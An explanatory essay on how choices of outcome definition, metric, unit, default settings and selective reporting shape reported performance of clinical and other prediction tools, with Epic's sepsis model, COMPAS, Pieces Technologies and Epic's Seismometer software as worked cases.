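Epic released version 2 of its sepsis model in 2022. Hospitals can retrain it on their own patients, and it defines sepsis using Sepsis-3, an international definition from 2016, instead of billing codes. Dutta and colleagues retrained it for Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts, and ran it for several months without showing clinicians the scores. They then evaluated the same predictions against three definitions of sepsis.

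SEP-1, the basis for judging the quality of US hospitals' care, requires organ dysfunction and signs of inflammation. Sepsis-3, which is common in research, requires organ dysfunction and a suspected infection. The Adult Sepsis Event (ASE), which the CDC uses to track sepsis across the population, counts patients who have organ dysfunction and stay on antibiotics.

The table also shows the AUPRC, which is the area under a curve of PPV against sensitivity at every threshold. A model that ranked patients at random would have an AUPRC roughly equal to the share of patients who are ill, so the last column shows the AUPRC divided by that share.

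| Definition | Share of visits with sepsis | AUROC | AUPRC | AUPRC compared with random ranking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SEP-1 | 1.2% | 0.94 | 0.16 | about 13 times |
| Sepsis-3 | 2.9% | 0.89 | 0.24 | about 8 times |
| ASE | 2.0% | 0.85 | 0.11 | about 6 times |

The model scores highest under SEP-1 by AUROC, but under Sepsis-3 by AUPRC. Dividing AUPRC by the score expected from random predictions, to correct for its favouring definitions with more cases, would put SEP-1 back on top. The researchers reported in their summary that performance was highest for Sepsis-3, without mentioning that this depends on the metric. They had no product to sell, so this kind of summary can occur without a commercial stake.

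The definition also affects how early the model seems to warn of sepsis. At thresholds the researchers picked by a common statistical rule, the typical warning came 3.4 hours before sepsis under Sepsis-3 and 1.4 hours before under ASE.

Epic's own figures for version 2 hold up well. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.88 under Sepsis-3 at the three health systems that supplied its training data, and Dutta and colleagues got 0.89 under the same definition, though local retraining probably helped. A hospital had more reason to ask whether Sepsis-3 was the right definition for its purpose than to doubt Epic's arithmetic.

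One of the old problems partly remained after the definition changed. As Dutta and colleagues computed it, Sepsis-3 dates the start of sepsis to a culture or antibiotics, so the recorded start still depends on what clinicians do. In their rerun of the Michigan test under Sepsis-3, Dutta and colleagues found no drop in AUROC when they removed predictions made after orders for blood cultures or antibiotics. But for patients with sepsis, dating the start this way had already removed nearly all of those predictions.

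Lactate tests aren't part of that clock, and when the researchers stopped at the first lactate order, the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.75. They nevertheless conclude that performance didn't degrade significantly before clinicians recognised sepsis. An AUROC of 0.75 is far better than version 1's 0.47, and the AUPRC rose to 0.38, perhaps because the mix of patients also changed. But the lactate result is more informative, and it shows a substantial drop in AUROC.

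### One score per stay or one per prediction

Tuttle and colleagues studied 31,951 stays at three hospitals in the Boston area. They found an AUROC of 0.86 per stay and 0.62 per prediction. For the per-stay figure, they gave each patient a single score. For patients with sepsis, this was the model's highest score in the eight hours before sepsis began. For everyone else, it was the highest score in the whole stay. For the per-prediction figure, they took each patient's highest score from the previous two hours, every hour, and checked whether sepsis began in the next eight hours.

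A hypothetical patient develops sepsis after five days in hospital. The model's score is high for one hour on the first day, which is a false alarm, then low until three hours before sepsis begins, when it rises and stays high. The per-stay method ignores the first day and counts the stay as a success. An evaluator who checks the current score once an hour would record one false alarm, five misses and three hits.

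The per-stay method needs hindsight, because nobody on the ward knows which eight hours will precede sepsis. It also excludes false alarms from earlier in the stays of patients with sepsis. Patients without sepsis could set off a false alarm at any time, but their median stay in the study was 4.7 hours, compared with 6.8 days for patients with sepsis, so there was little time for false alarms. All of this raises the AUROC.

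This bias can have the opposite effect at another hospital. At Michigan, where Kamran and colleagues studied only admitted patients, half of those with sepsis met the criteria within five hours, while the median stay for patients without sepsis was 86 hours. Patients without sepsis therefore typically had far longer to reach a high score by chance. Taking the highest score per stay may have made version 1 look worse, and could help explain an AUROC slightly below 0.5.

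The fall from 0.86 to 0.62 is also unusually large. Dutta and colleagues, also looking eight hours ahead, got AUROCs of 0.89 per stay and 0.84 per prediction. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, a test at four health systems, reported 0.82 to 0.92 per stay and 0.75 to 0.85 per prediction. One difference is that Tuttle and colleagues calculated a separate AUROC for each hour after admission and averaged them, so they compared only patients who had been in hospital equally long. They also used a version of the model that had not been retrained on local patients.

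Changing the unit has a bigger practical effect on false alarms. There were about 6 false alerts for each true one when counted per stay, and 24 when counted per prediction. The 2021 Michigan study found a similar gap with version 1. Clinicians would have to examine 8 flagged patients to find one who had sepsis at some point in the stay. If they responded to every high score, they would need 109 examinations to find one patient who developed sepsis within the next four hours.

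Per-prediction scoring can mislead too. A nurse needs only one good alert, but this method counts each earlier hour without one as a miss. It also captures little of how hospitals will use the alerts. Many mute them for a while after a false alarm. When Tuttle and colleagues muted alerts for eight hours, the AUROC fell to 0.53 because early false alarms had silenced the warnings closer to the onset of sepsis.

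The per-stay unit is the usual choice in clinical research, and the critics of version 1 used it as well. Kamran and colleagues defend it by arguing that a real system sends an alert the first time a patient's score crosses the threshold. Reporting one score per stay is therefore not evidence of a motive on its own. It would be more telling if a company had calculated both figures and published only the higher one.

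### Epic's replies

Epic disputed the 2021 study, telling MedCity News (2021) that the researchers hadn't accounted for the analysis and fine-tuning a hospital should do before switching the model on. It also said their threshold was low and would produce more false alarms. But the threshold was within Epic's own recommended range. The model missed 67% of cases at that threshold, and raising it would have made the model miss more. The choice of threshold also can't explain the AUROC of 0.63, since AUROC covers all thresholds.

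Epic explained the redesign to Becker's Hospital Review in *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (2022). The company said that sepsis has no universally accepted definition and that Sepsis-3 didn't exist when it developed the first model. It said doctors from leading health organisations had helped it decide that Sepsis-3 was the best choice for the new model. Epic also said that it began work on version 2 in February 2021, four months before the Michigan study came out.

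The training data for version 1 end in 2015, and Sepsis-3 appeared in early 2016, which explains why Epic didn't use that definition at the start. The timing doesn't explain why the company chose billing codes alone, which Singh said was not the norm. Epic also had about five years in which it could have retested version 1 under the new definition and told customers the result.

Epic's main reply has been that patients do better in hospitals that use the model. How patients fare is a different measure from AUROC, and arguably a better one, since hospitals buy a warning system to save lives. The strongest evidence comes from MetroHealth, a public hospital system in Cleveland. *Improving Timeliness of Antibiotic Administration Using a Provider and Pharmacist Facing Sepsis* (Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) describes a randomised trial of 598 patients in its emergency department.

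For 285 of these patients, the model could trigger a flag in the medical record and a notice to the department's pharmacist. The other 313 received the usual care. The median time from arrival to antibiotics was 2.3 hours in the flag group and 3.0 hours in the usual-care group. Over 28 days, the flag group also had more days alive and out of hospital, with a median of 24.1 compared with 22.5. The groups didn't differ in how often they received antibiotics or fluids, so the faster treatment didn't come from giving antibiotics to everyone.

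Tarabichi said in a Case Western Reserve University announcement that other studies had tested the score in isolation, which isn't how hospitals would use it. The criticism is fair, and the trial is compatible with the poor results from Michigan, because even a mediocre score might help if it prompts a pharmacist to look at the right patient an hour sooner. The trial also took place in an emergency department, where version 1 seems to have done better than it did on Michigan's wards.

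The trial can't show how much of the benefit came from Epic's model, because the intervention group had both the flag and the pharmacist, and the comparison group had neither. A third group, in which a simple checklist alerted the pharmacist, would have helped to separate their effects. Tarabichi told Relias Media, in *Two Similar Studies, Two Different Conclusions*, that the care team, not the tool, had saved lives.

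Epic's account was slightly more favorable to the product. In Siwicki's interview *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research on its sepsis early warning*, Epic's Emily Barey said that patients got antibiotics "almost an hour faster" and lived longer. The median times differed by about 42 minutes, and the trial's measure combined survival with time out of hospital. But she also said that the model was only the first step and that MetroHealth's teamwork mattered.

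Barey also compared Epic's model with SIRS, an older checklist based on signs such as temperature and heart rate. In Epic's own analysis, the model identified about 10% more patients with sepsis than SIRS while flagging 27% fewer patients overall. But in an outside study from 2023, the model missed a larger share of real cases than SIRS and gave later warnings, though it was more accurate at high thresholds. Epic answered that the study had tested the old version.

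When the second Michigan study appeared in 2024, Epic pointed to hospitals that had reported giving antibiotics about 40 minutes sooner and 44% lower odds of death from sepsis. The 40-minute figure matches the MetroHealth trial. The 44% figure comes from Cull and colleagues, who compared death rates before and after a hospital introduced alerts. Dutta and colleagues consider that result highly vulnerable to bias, because the study used billing codes to decide who had sepsis, and staff who are watching for sepsis will diagnose milder cases.

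An invented example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose a hospital diagnoses 100 patients with sepsis one year and 20 of them die. The next year it introduces alerts and diagnoses 60 more patients with mild cases it would previously have missed, all of whom survive. If 20 patients die again, the death rate falls from 20% to 12.5% and the odds of death fall by 43%, even though no lives have been saved. A 44% reduction in this kind of study is therefore weak evidence, although the reported improvement may have been real.

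Other hospitals have seen no benefit. Kamran and colleagues cite work by Burgin and colleagues in which the model didn't reduce the time to antibiotics. Quoting only successful customers can mislead in the same way as publishing only favourable drug trials.

*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 22 outside studies of Epic's prediction tools, covering 2.3 million patients. The sepsis model's average AUROC was 0.65. That was below the range Epic had reported as plausible, as were the averages for two other tools, according to TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*.

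Epic replied that most of the studies concerned its first-generation models, and that it already advises customers to validate and customise them locally. It has also released Seismometer, open-source software that hospitals can use for validation. Epic is right about the older models, and its figures for version 2 have held up much better. Models also normally do worse in new hospitals than in the ones that supplied their training data, even when nobody has a stake in the result. The average of 0.65 is good evidence that hospitals should not have relied on Epic's original figures, but much weaker evidence about why those figures were high.

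### COMPAS and two meanings of fairness

Most doctors would agree that an evaluation of a sepsis warning should leave out predictions made after the patient already has sepsis. In other cases, two sides can choose rival metrics and both have a good argument. The best-known example is COMPAS, a program made by Northpointe (now Equivant) that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. Some US courts consult the scores when deciding matters such as bail.

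Angwin, Larson and colleagues (2016), in *Machine Bias*, an investigation for the news organisation ProPublica, obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. They checked who was booked into jail for a new offence within two years, and treated scores of 5 or more as a prediction of reoffending. The results for Black and white defendants were as follows:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
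| --- | --- | --- |
| Reoffended within two years | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate: share of non-reoffenders whom COMPAS flagged | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate: share of reoffenders whom COMPAS did not flag | 28% | 48% |
| PPV: share of flagged defendants who reoffended | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica focused on error rates. Among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS had flagged Black defendants as higher risk almost twice as often as white defendants, and ProPublica called the program biased against Black people.

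Replying for Northpointe in *COMPAS Risk Scales*, Dieterich, Mendoza and Brennan (2016) argued that the proper test was predictive parity, which means that a flag should be about equally reliable whatever the defendant's race. COMPAS did reasonably well by that standard, since 63% of flagged Black defendants and 59% of flagged white defendants reoffended.

Northpointe had an obvious stake in preferring predictive parity, and ProPublica's reporters had a milder one in finding a scandal. But both metrics measure something reasonable to care about. A judge who sees a high score wants to know how likely the person is to reoffend, and would be misled if the same score meant different things for different races. Defendants who won't reoffend care about their chance of being flagged anyway, and can reasonably object if it is twice as high for Black people.

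Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact*, shows that the two metrics are mathematically related. In a group of N people, p is the base rate, the share who reoffend. FNR and FPR are the false negative and false positive rates defined in the table.

The group contains pN reoffenders, and the program flags a share 1 − FNR of them, so it makes pN × (1 − FNR) correct flags.

For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false ones. If PPV is 0.6, for example, 4 flags are false for every 6 that are correct. The number of false flags is therefore pN × (1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV.

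The false positive rate is the number of false flags divided by the number of non-reoffenders, which is (1 − p)N. The N cancels out and leaves:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Suppose a program predicts reoffending in two groups of 1,000 people, and that 50% of the first group and 40% of the second reoffend. In both groups, 60% of the people it flags reoffend (a PPV of 0.6), and it misses 40% of reoffenders (an FNR of 0.4). In the first group, it correctly flags 300 of the 500 reoffenders. It must also flag 200 of the 500 non-reoffenders to give a PPV of 0.6, so the false positive rate is 40%. In the second group, it correctly flags 240 of 400 reoffenders and wrongly flags 160 of 600 non-reoffenders, a false positive rate of about 27%. The false positive rates have to differ because the base rates do, even though the PPV and FNR are the same in both groups.

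One could equalize the false positive rates by letting the false negative rates differ. In the example, the program would have to miss only 10% of reoffenders in the group with the lower base rate while still missing 40% in the other. That would create a new inequality, and a program might not be accurate enough to miss so few. Unless base rates are equal or the predictions are extremely good, somebody has to decide which kind of equality to give up.

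Unequal base rates explain only part of the gap in false positive rates in Broward County. The ratio of reoffenders to non-reoffenders was 1.63 times as high among Black defendants, which alone would make their false positive rate 1.63 times as high, but it was 1.91 times as high. COMPAS also flagged a larger share of Black reoffenders, which raised the false positive rate for Black defendants further, and its slightly higher PPV for them only partly offset this.

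The base rates depend on how the outcome is defined. ProPublica's data record who was arrested and booked, not who committed a crime. If police are more likely to arrest Black people for the same behaviour, the measured base rate for Black defendants is too high, and a flag that looks equally reliable for both races may not be. Both sides use these arrest records, so switching between their metrics wouldn't fix the problem.

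COMPAS is a harder conflict of interest to judge than version 1 of the sepsis model, because although Northpointe chose the metric that suited it, no neutral expert could have chosen one that satisfied everybody. The remedy is to publish the full counts of correct and incorrect predictions for each group, so that readers can calculate whichever rate they care about. ProPublica published its data, which let others work out what the dispute was about.

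### A metric that the vendor invented

PPV and the false positive rate have standard definitions, so outsiders can at least check whether a company calculated them correctly. A company that invents its own metric can make even that check impossible. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells AI software that summarises patients' conditions and treatment for hospital staff. Such software sometimes hallucinates, meaning it produces statements with no basis in the patient's record. Pieces advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000.

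A hospital can't interpret that figure without knowing what counts as a hallucination, who decides whether one is severe, and what the 100,000 refers to. Suppose reviewers check 100,000 summaries of ten statements each, find 500 summaries with one invented statement, and judge 5 of those statements to be severe. From the same results, the company could report that 1 summary in 200 contains a hallucination, that there are 5 severe hallucinations per 100,000 summaries, or that there are 0.5 per 100,000 statements. Only the last rate is below 1 per 100,000.

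Such a low rate is also hard to establish. Even if reviewers found no severe hallucinations, they would need to check about 300,000 randomly chosen cases to be 95% confident that the true rate was below 1 in 100,000. If they checked 10,000 cases and found none, they could rule out only rates above about 30 in 100,000.

The Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, investigated Pieces and announced a settlement in September 2024. His office alleged that the company's figures were probably inaccurate and might have deceived hospitals about the product's safety. At least four large Texas hospitals were using the product with real patients' data. Pieces denied any wrongdoing and said it had stated its hallucination rate accurately. The settlement meant that no court ruled on the allegations.

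The agreement runs for five years. If Pieces advertises a metric for its AI products, it must explain what the metric means and how it calculated the figure, or hire an independent auditor to substantiate its claims. It must also tell customers about harmful uses of its products that it knows or should know about. Pieces can still invent metrics and choose the ones that make its software look good, but a hospital that reads the definition can tell whether "severe" covers the errors it is worried about.

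## Default thresholds and settings

A vendor can influence an evaluation even when it publishes every definition and lets users change every setting, because it still chooses the defaults, which apply unless somebody changes them. Evaluation software may have defaults for the alert threshold, the period before an illness in which a warning counts, or how large a gap between two groups of patients counts as unfair.

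Changing a default takes more work than keeping it. Before a hospital can sensibly replace an alert threshold, it has to find out how many cases the model catches and how many false alarms it raises at other thresholds. That takes data, an analyst and some agreement among the doctors. The change can also be risky for the employee who makes it, because colleagues are more likely to blame someone whose new setting leads to a missed case than someone who followed the manufacturer's advice.

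Defaults can also look like technical facts. Suppose a program asks a senior nurse how many well patients her staff are willing to examine for each ill one they find. She will recognise this as a question about her own ward, and might talk to her colleagues before answering. If the program instead displays "alert threshold: 6", she may never realise that someone at the company has already made that choice for her.

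Vendors have good reasons to supply defaults. Software needs starting values, and a company that has seen its model run in hundreds of hospitals may know better than any one hospital which values work. But the company also gains if those values make its product look good.

### How many hospitals test their models

A hospital that tests a model on its own patients may notice that a default doesn't suit them. In a 2025 article in *Health Affairs*, Paige Nong of the University of Minnesota and her colleagues used a 2023 survey of 2,425 US hospitals to estimate how common such testing is. McDill (2025), in *New study analyzes hospitals' use of AI-assisted predictive tools*, reports that 65% of the hospitals used predictive models, and that 61% of those tested the models for accuracy and 44% for bias. So only about 40% of all the hospitals used predictive models and tested their accuracy.

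These figures depend on how much testing a hospital must do to be counted as testing its models. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025), a US government report, used the same survey and its 2024 successor. It separated hospitals that tested all or most of their models from those that tested only some or a few. The percentages below are shares of the hospitals that used predictive AI.

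| What hospitals tested | 2023 | 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy of all or most models | 63% | 71% |
| Accuracy of at least a few models | 80% | 82% |
| Bias in all or most models | 44% | 57% |
| Bias in at least a few models | 73% | 74% |

Nong's figures are close to the 2023 figures for all or most models, so her team probably didn't count hospitals that tested only a few. Someone could quote 44% to alarm the public about bias or 73% to reassure it, both from the same survey and year.

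The higher figures may be overstated, since hospitals reported on themselves and only about half responded. The survey went to the person who knew most about the hospital's information technology, typically its chief information officer. Even so, 15% of the hospitals said in 2024 that they didn't know whether they tested for accuracy, and 21% didn't know whether they tested for bias.

Testing is less common among the hospitals that depend most on vendors. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*, Nong's team found that hospitals that built their own models tested more often. The team attributes this to the similar skills needed to build and test a model. Nearly four in five hospitals used models from the company that supplied their medical records software, and 24% used no others.

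Chang and colleagues found that hospitals using the market leader's records software were more likely to test for accuracy and bias than hospitals using other vendors' software. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) identifies the market leader as Epic, which 53% of hospitals used in 2025. The difference may come from the hospitals' money and staff rather than anything Epic does.

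The surveys asked whether hospitals test their models, not whether they reconsider the default settings. A hospital can carefully measure a model's accuracy and still leave every setting as the vendor delivered it, so the share of hospitals that have examined the defaults is probably lower than the share that test their models.

Hospitals can also be slow to change the model itself. By August 2025, about three years after version 2 of Epic's sepsis model came out, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, but more than 100 organisations were still using version 1, according to Epic's figures in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. This is only indirect evidence about defaults, because switching versions takes more effort than changing a threshold. Hospitals may want to retrain the new version on local data.

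Some hospital leaders think hospitals that can't check their AI models shouldn't use them. Christopher Longhurst, the chief medical officer of UC San Diego Health, said in a 2024 interview republished by UC San Diego that vendors and hospitals share responsibility for oversight. He expected some hospitals to object that they can't afford an oversight committee, and replied, "you shouldn't be doing AI alerts." Small hospitals that use the alerts without one depend the most on the vendor having chosen good defaults.

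### One model and four thresholds

A threshold that works in one hospital can work badly in another. *Multicenter Prospective Validation* covers 227,091 visits to four US health systems that used version 2 of the sepsis model. The researchers included Andrew Wong and Karandeep Singh, who had published the Michigan study that criticized version 1. For each health system, the researchers found the score, from 0 to 100, at which the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

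| Health system | AUROC | Score needed to catch 60% of cases | PPV at that score | Sepsis cases left out of the test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% | 30.1% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% | 15.4% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% | 9.8% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% | 20.0% |

Emory's threshold of 37 would have caught fewer than 60% of Michigan's sepsis cases, and probably far fewer. Emory would have caught more cases with Michigan's threshold of 14, but its staff would also have received more false alarms. Each system had retrained the model on its own patients, which may have changed the scale of the scores. Michigan and Oregon also treat more complicated cases, and a larger share of their sepsis cases began after the patient had left the emergency department, when sepsis is harder to predict.

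The researchers chose the 60% target so that they could compare the four systems. A hospital might find missing 40% of cases unacceptable, or might find that even this target produces too many alarms. At these thresholds, staff would have to respond to between 24 and 69 high scores to find one patient who developed sepsis within the next four hours.

The last column of the table results from a recommendation by Epic. In its own tests, Epic had found that the model's scores varied a lot during a patient's first hour if the result of a complete blood count, a routine laboratory test, wasn't available yet. It therefore advised ignoring those scores. The researchers followed this advice and excluded patients who then had no usable score before their sepsis began. These patients made up 9.8% to 30.1% of sepsis cases.

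The 60% figure covers only the sepsis cases that the test included. Out of 100 sepsis cases at Michigan, the test left out about 30, and the model caught 60% of the other 70, or 42. At Emory it caught about 54 out of 100. If the excluded patients count as misses, the model's sensitivity was between 42% and 54% at the four systems.

Leaving these patients out is reasonable when measuring how well the model predicts sepsis, because they met the criteria almost as soon as they arrived, which left hardly any time for a prediction. But a manager who wants to know how many of the hospital's sepsis patients the alert could help needs the lower figures. The researchers warned hospitals about this limitation and published the exclusion rates, from which a careful reader can calculate those figures.

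Following a vendor's advice can introduce the vendor's choices into an independent study. The researchers had sound reasons to follow Epic's advice, since they were testing the model as Epic said hospitals should use it, and Epic could otherwise have objected that they had tested it incorrectly. For consistency, they also left the same patients out when they tested version 1, although Epic's advice concerned only version 2.

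The study's results were mostly favorable to Epic. Epic had told the researchers that version 2 reached an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86 at its three test sites, slightly below the range that Dutta and colleagues cite. Michigan's AUROC was just below Epic's range, Oregon's was within it, and those of the other two systems were well above it. Version 2 also outperformed version 1 at all four systems, where version 1's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84.

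Version 2 also didn't seem to depend much on doctors having already noticed the illness. When the researchers counted only predictions made before the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, the AUROC fell by 0.01 to 0.03, a much smaller drop than Dutta and colleagues found when they stopped at the first lactate order. However, the model was already sending alerts during the study. An alert could prompt a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, which are part of the researchers' definition of sepsis, and this would make the model look more accurate. The effect was probably small, because the share of patients with sepsis stayed about the same after the hospitals introduced version 2.

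### Epic's testing software

Epic released Seismometer, its free validation software, in May 2024. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic releases open-source AI validation tool for health systems* reported a concern that such a powerful vendor had a conflict of interest in developing tools to validate AI models. Corey Miller, a vice president at Epic, answered that the software is "completely agnostic to any of our code" and works with both Epic's models and other developers'.

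Miller's answer addresses the concern that Seismometer might treat a rival's model differently from Epic's, but a setting that applies equally to every model can still suit some better than others. For example, if the software ignored early false alarms, it would help any model that raises many of them.

A hospital gives Seismometer two tables. One lists the model's predictions and their times, and the other lists events, such as the start of sepsis. The software then has to work out which predictions to judge against which event. Epic's *seismometer.configuration.model.Event*, a reference page for programmers, describes three settings that matter here:

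- The window is the number of hours before the event in which a prediction counts. The software sets no window unless the user does.
- The offset is how long before the event the window closes. The default is zero, so a prediction made one minute before sepsis begins still counts.
- The aggregation method decides which score represents a patient if the user wants only one score for each. The default is the highest.

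If a patient has the event, the software ignores predictions that fall outside the window.

The sample configuration in Epic's *User Guide* has a six-hour window and no offset. Suppose a hospital uses these settings for a sepsis model that scores every patient every 15 minutes. One patient's score rises above the alert threshold three times, at hours 5, 20 and 47 of the stay, and sepsis begins at hour 48. The window runs from hour 42 to hour 48, so only the alert at hour 47 counts. If the hospital asks for one score per patient, Seismometer records one success. A nurse who responded to all three alerts might count one correct alert and two false ones.

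The rule is different for patients who never develop sepsis. According to Epic's *seismometer.data.pandas_helpers.event_score*, the software uses the highest score linked to the event if there is one, and otherwise the highest score overall. If patient B has alerts at the same three hours but never gets sepsis, the software therefore records one false alarm. Taken literally, the documentation gives these results for the two patients together:

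| How alerts are counted | True alerts | False alerts | PPV |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Six-hour window, one score per patient | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Six-hour window, every prediction | 1 | 3 | 25% |
| No alerts ignored | 1 | 5 | 17% |

The middle row shows that analysing every prediction still leaves out patient A's two early alerts. Seismometer seems to apply the window when it first loads the data, before the user decides whether to group the scores by patient. To count those alerts as false, a hospital would have to change how it links predictions to events.

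The early alerts may not deserve to count as false, since an infection may already have been developing at hour 20, and perhaps even at hour 5. With a 30-hour window, the alert at hour 20 would count as correct, and with a 48-hour window, the one at hour 5 would too. Ignoring such alerts is a compromise between counting them as correct and counting them as false, but it hides the work they cause on the ward.

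The offset can matter just as much. If the hospital counts a warning as useful only if it comes at least two hours before sepsis, it can set the offset to two. The six-hour window then runs from hour 40 to hour 46. Patient A's score stayed below the threshold throughout that time, so the software now records a miss for the same model and patient.

These settings resemble the per-stay method that raised the sepsis model's AUROC in the study by Tuttle and colleagues. But by default, Seismometer doesn't group scores by patient, either in its main performance charts (Epic's *seismometer.api.plot_model_evaluation*) or when comparing groups of patients (Epic's *seismometer.api.plot_cohort_evaluation*).

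That default tends to make a sepsis model look worse, so a company that wanted to flatter its own model would have turned grouping on. In the study of four health systems, the AUROC was lower per prediction than per stay at all four. Sensitivity can fall much further. Patient A has about 24 scores in the six-hour window, and only one is above the threshold, so the model's sensitivity for this patient is 100% with grouping and about 4% without it.

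The six-hour window is probably just a placeholder, and it doesn't look like an attempt to flatter the model either. It comes from an example about predicting whether patients with diabetes will return to hospital within 30 days, for which six hours makes little sense. But a busy analyst might copy it into a sepsis evaluation without thinking.

The settings that a model's developer supplies may matter more than the software's own defaults. Epic's *Getting Started* says that the developer should provide much of the configuration, which hospitals can then modify. A hospital that tests Epic's sepsis model would therefore probably begin with Epic's choice of outcome and window. This is sensible, because the developer knows what the model is supposed to predict, but it also lets the party with the largest stake in the result choose the test's initial settings.

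Hospitals can check that draft by reading the public code and changing any of the settings described above. The software also plots sensitivity, specificity and PPV at every threshold, which makes it harder for a developer to hide poor performance by choosing a convenient threshold. Epic's sample data include two sepsis labels, which use different definitions and are about nine minutes apart, so a hospital could test the same predictions against both.

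Nothing in the documentation shows that Epic chose the defaults to favour its own models. Seismometer may also lead to more testing. Epic says it automates the most time-consuming part of testing, getting the data into the right form. A hospital that would otherwise do no testing is better off with an evaluation that uses somewhat generous settings, provided its staff know what the settings are.

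### The 25% fairness margin

Seismometer can also check whether a model works equally well for different groups of patients. It calculates a metric, such as sensitivity, for each group and divides it by the same metric for the largest group. The *User Guide* gives 25% as an example of a fairness threshold, meaning the largest relative difference that the software will treat as acceptable. The ratio then has to satisfy:

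1 ÷ 1.25 ≤ metric for the group ÷ metric for the largest group ≤ 1.25

The limits are 0.8 and 1.25, so the ratio of two groups' sensitivities can be up to 20% below 1 or 25% above it. With these limits, the result doesn't depend on which group comes first in the division, because if one group's sensitivity is 0.8 times another's, the second group's is 1.25 times the first's.

The result depends on the metric. Suppose a model catches 90% of sepsis cases in the largest group and 75% in a smaller one. The ratio is 0.83, which is within the limits. But the model misses 10% of cases in the largest group and 25% in the smaller one, so it is 2.5 times as likely to miss a case in the smaller group, which is far outside the limits. A hospital that compared only sensitivity, the share of cases caught, would see no warning.

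The lower limit of 0.8 matches the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb for spotting possible discrimination in hiring. Under that rule, it is a warning sign if an employer selects applicants from one group at less than 80% of the rate for the most successful group. The *User Guide* doesn't mention the rule, and the match may be a coincidence, since 25% is a natural round number. But anyone who knows the rule might assume the software's limit has some legal authority.

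Even in hiring, the four-fifths rule has less authority than many programmers think. *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* (Raghavan and Kim, 2026) points out that it is not a legal rule for establishing discrimination, and calls it a crude test that will often flag harmless practices and miss ones that deserve scrutiny.

The test can wrongly fail small employers and wrongly pass large ones. If a shop hires 4 of 10 male applicants and 3 of 10 female applicants, the ratio is 0.75 and the shop fails, although hiring one more woman would have made the rates equal. If a large company hires 5,000 of 10,000 men and 4,100 of 10,000 women, the ratio is 0.82 and the company passes, although chance would almost never produce a gap that large among so many applicants.

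Hospitals can have the same problem with small groups. Epic's sample configuration sets a minimum group size of 10. Suppose a model catches 80% of sepsis cases in the largest group. In a group with 10 cases, it would pass if it caught 7 and fail if it caught 6, so the result could depend on one patient.

Watkins and Chen (2024), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, criticise the way software developers have adopted the rule. Disparate impact is the part of US discrimination law that covers practices that look neutral but harm one group more than another. The rule is only one part of that law, and Watkins and Chen argue that the field of responsible AI has treated it as the whole. Turning the rule into a simple formula leaves out the context that made it relevant and makes it easy to apply where it is irrelevant. *Common fairness metrics*, part of the documentation for the Fairlearn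 fairness toolkit, discusses a "very common misuse" of fairness metrics in its section on the rule.

This criticism applies only partly to Seismometer, because Epic doesn't claim that its limit has any legal meaning. The *User Guide* also sensibly warns hospitals that the audit is for experts who understand the model and its use, that a flagged difference may have a good explanation, and that a model can't satisfy many definitions of fairness at once. These warnings mostly concern flagged differences. Hospitals also need to know that an unflagged difference can be serious, as in the example where the model missed 10% of cases in one group and 25% in the other.

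### When a critic keeps the default

A default can also help a vendor's critics. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights organisation, tested Amazon's face recognition software, Rekognition, by comparing photographs of members of Congress with police mugshots. The ACLU used the default confidence threshold, which determines how similar two faces must be before the software reports a match. Rekognition wrongly matched some members with people in the mugshots. Amazon objected that police should use a much higher threshold.

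The ACLU opposed police use of face recognition, so it had a stake in finding errors, and a lower threshold produces more false matches. But keeping the default, which Amazon had chosen, also protected the ACLU from the accusation that it had searched for the most embarrassing setting.

The strength of Amazon's objection depends largely on whether police departments follow the company's advice or keep the default threshold. The ACLU's test exaggerated the risk of a false match for departments that follow the advice, but represented it fairly for those that keep the default. A company that considers its default unsuitable for police work could also do more than give advice, for example by requiring police customers to choose a threshold before their first search.

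A higher threshold also makes the software fail to recognise more of the people who really are in the database. To defend the software, the company therefore has to show both that false matches disappear at a high threshold and how many true matches remain.

Epic's complaint about the threshold in the 2021 Michigan study was similar. Such a complaint is hard to assess if the vendor names the right threshold only after a bad result. A vendor could advertise the high sensitivity that a low threshold gives, then tell critics who find too many false alarms that they should have used a higher one. To prevent this, a buyer can ask the vendor to name the threshold for a particular use before the test, and to report the false alarms and missed cases at that threshold.

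## Choosing which tests to run and report

The company that runs a test can decide whether to publish the result, even when nobody disputes the test's settings. Selective reporting means publishing some results and omitting others in a way that makes a system look better than the full set would, even if every published number is accurate. *Benchmarking is Broken* uses the term for developers who highlight the tasks that suit their model, which makes it seem good at everything. Developers can also test several versions of a system and publish only the best score, or compare their system with weak competitors.

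### Choosing among benchmarks

In *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, Roque, Soares and colleagues (2024) measured how much the choice of benchmarks can change a ranking. They ran 13 forecasting methods, which predict things like road traffic or tourist numbers from past values, on 13 public datasets. They then looked for the combinations of datasets on which each method ranked highest.

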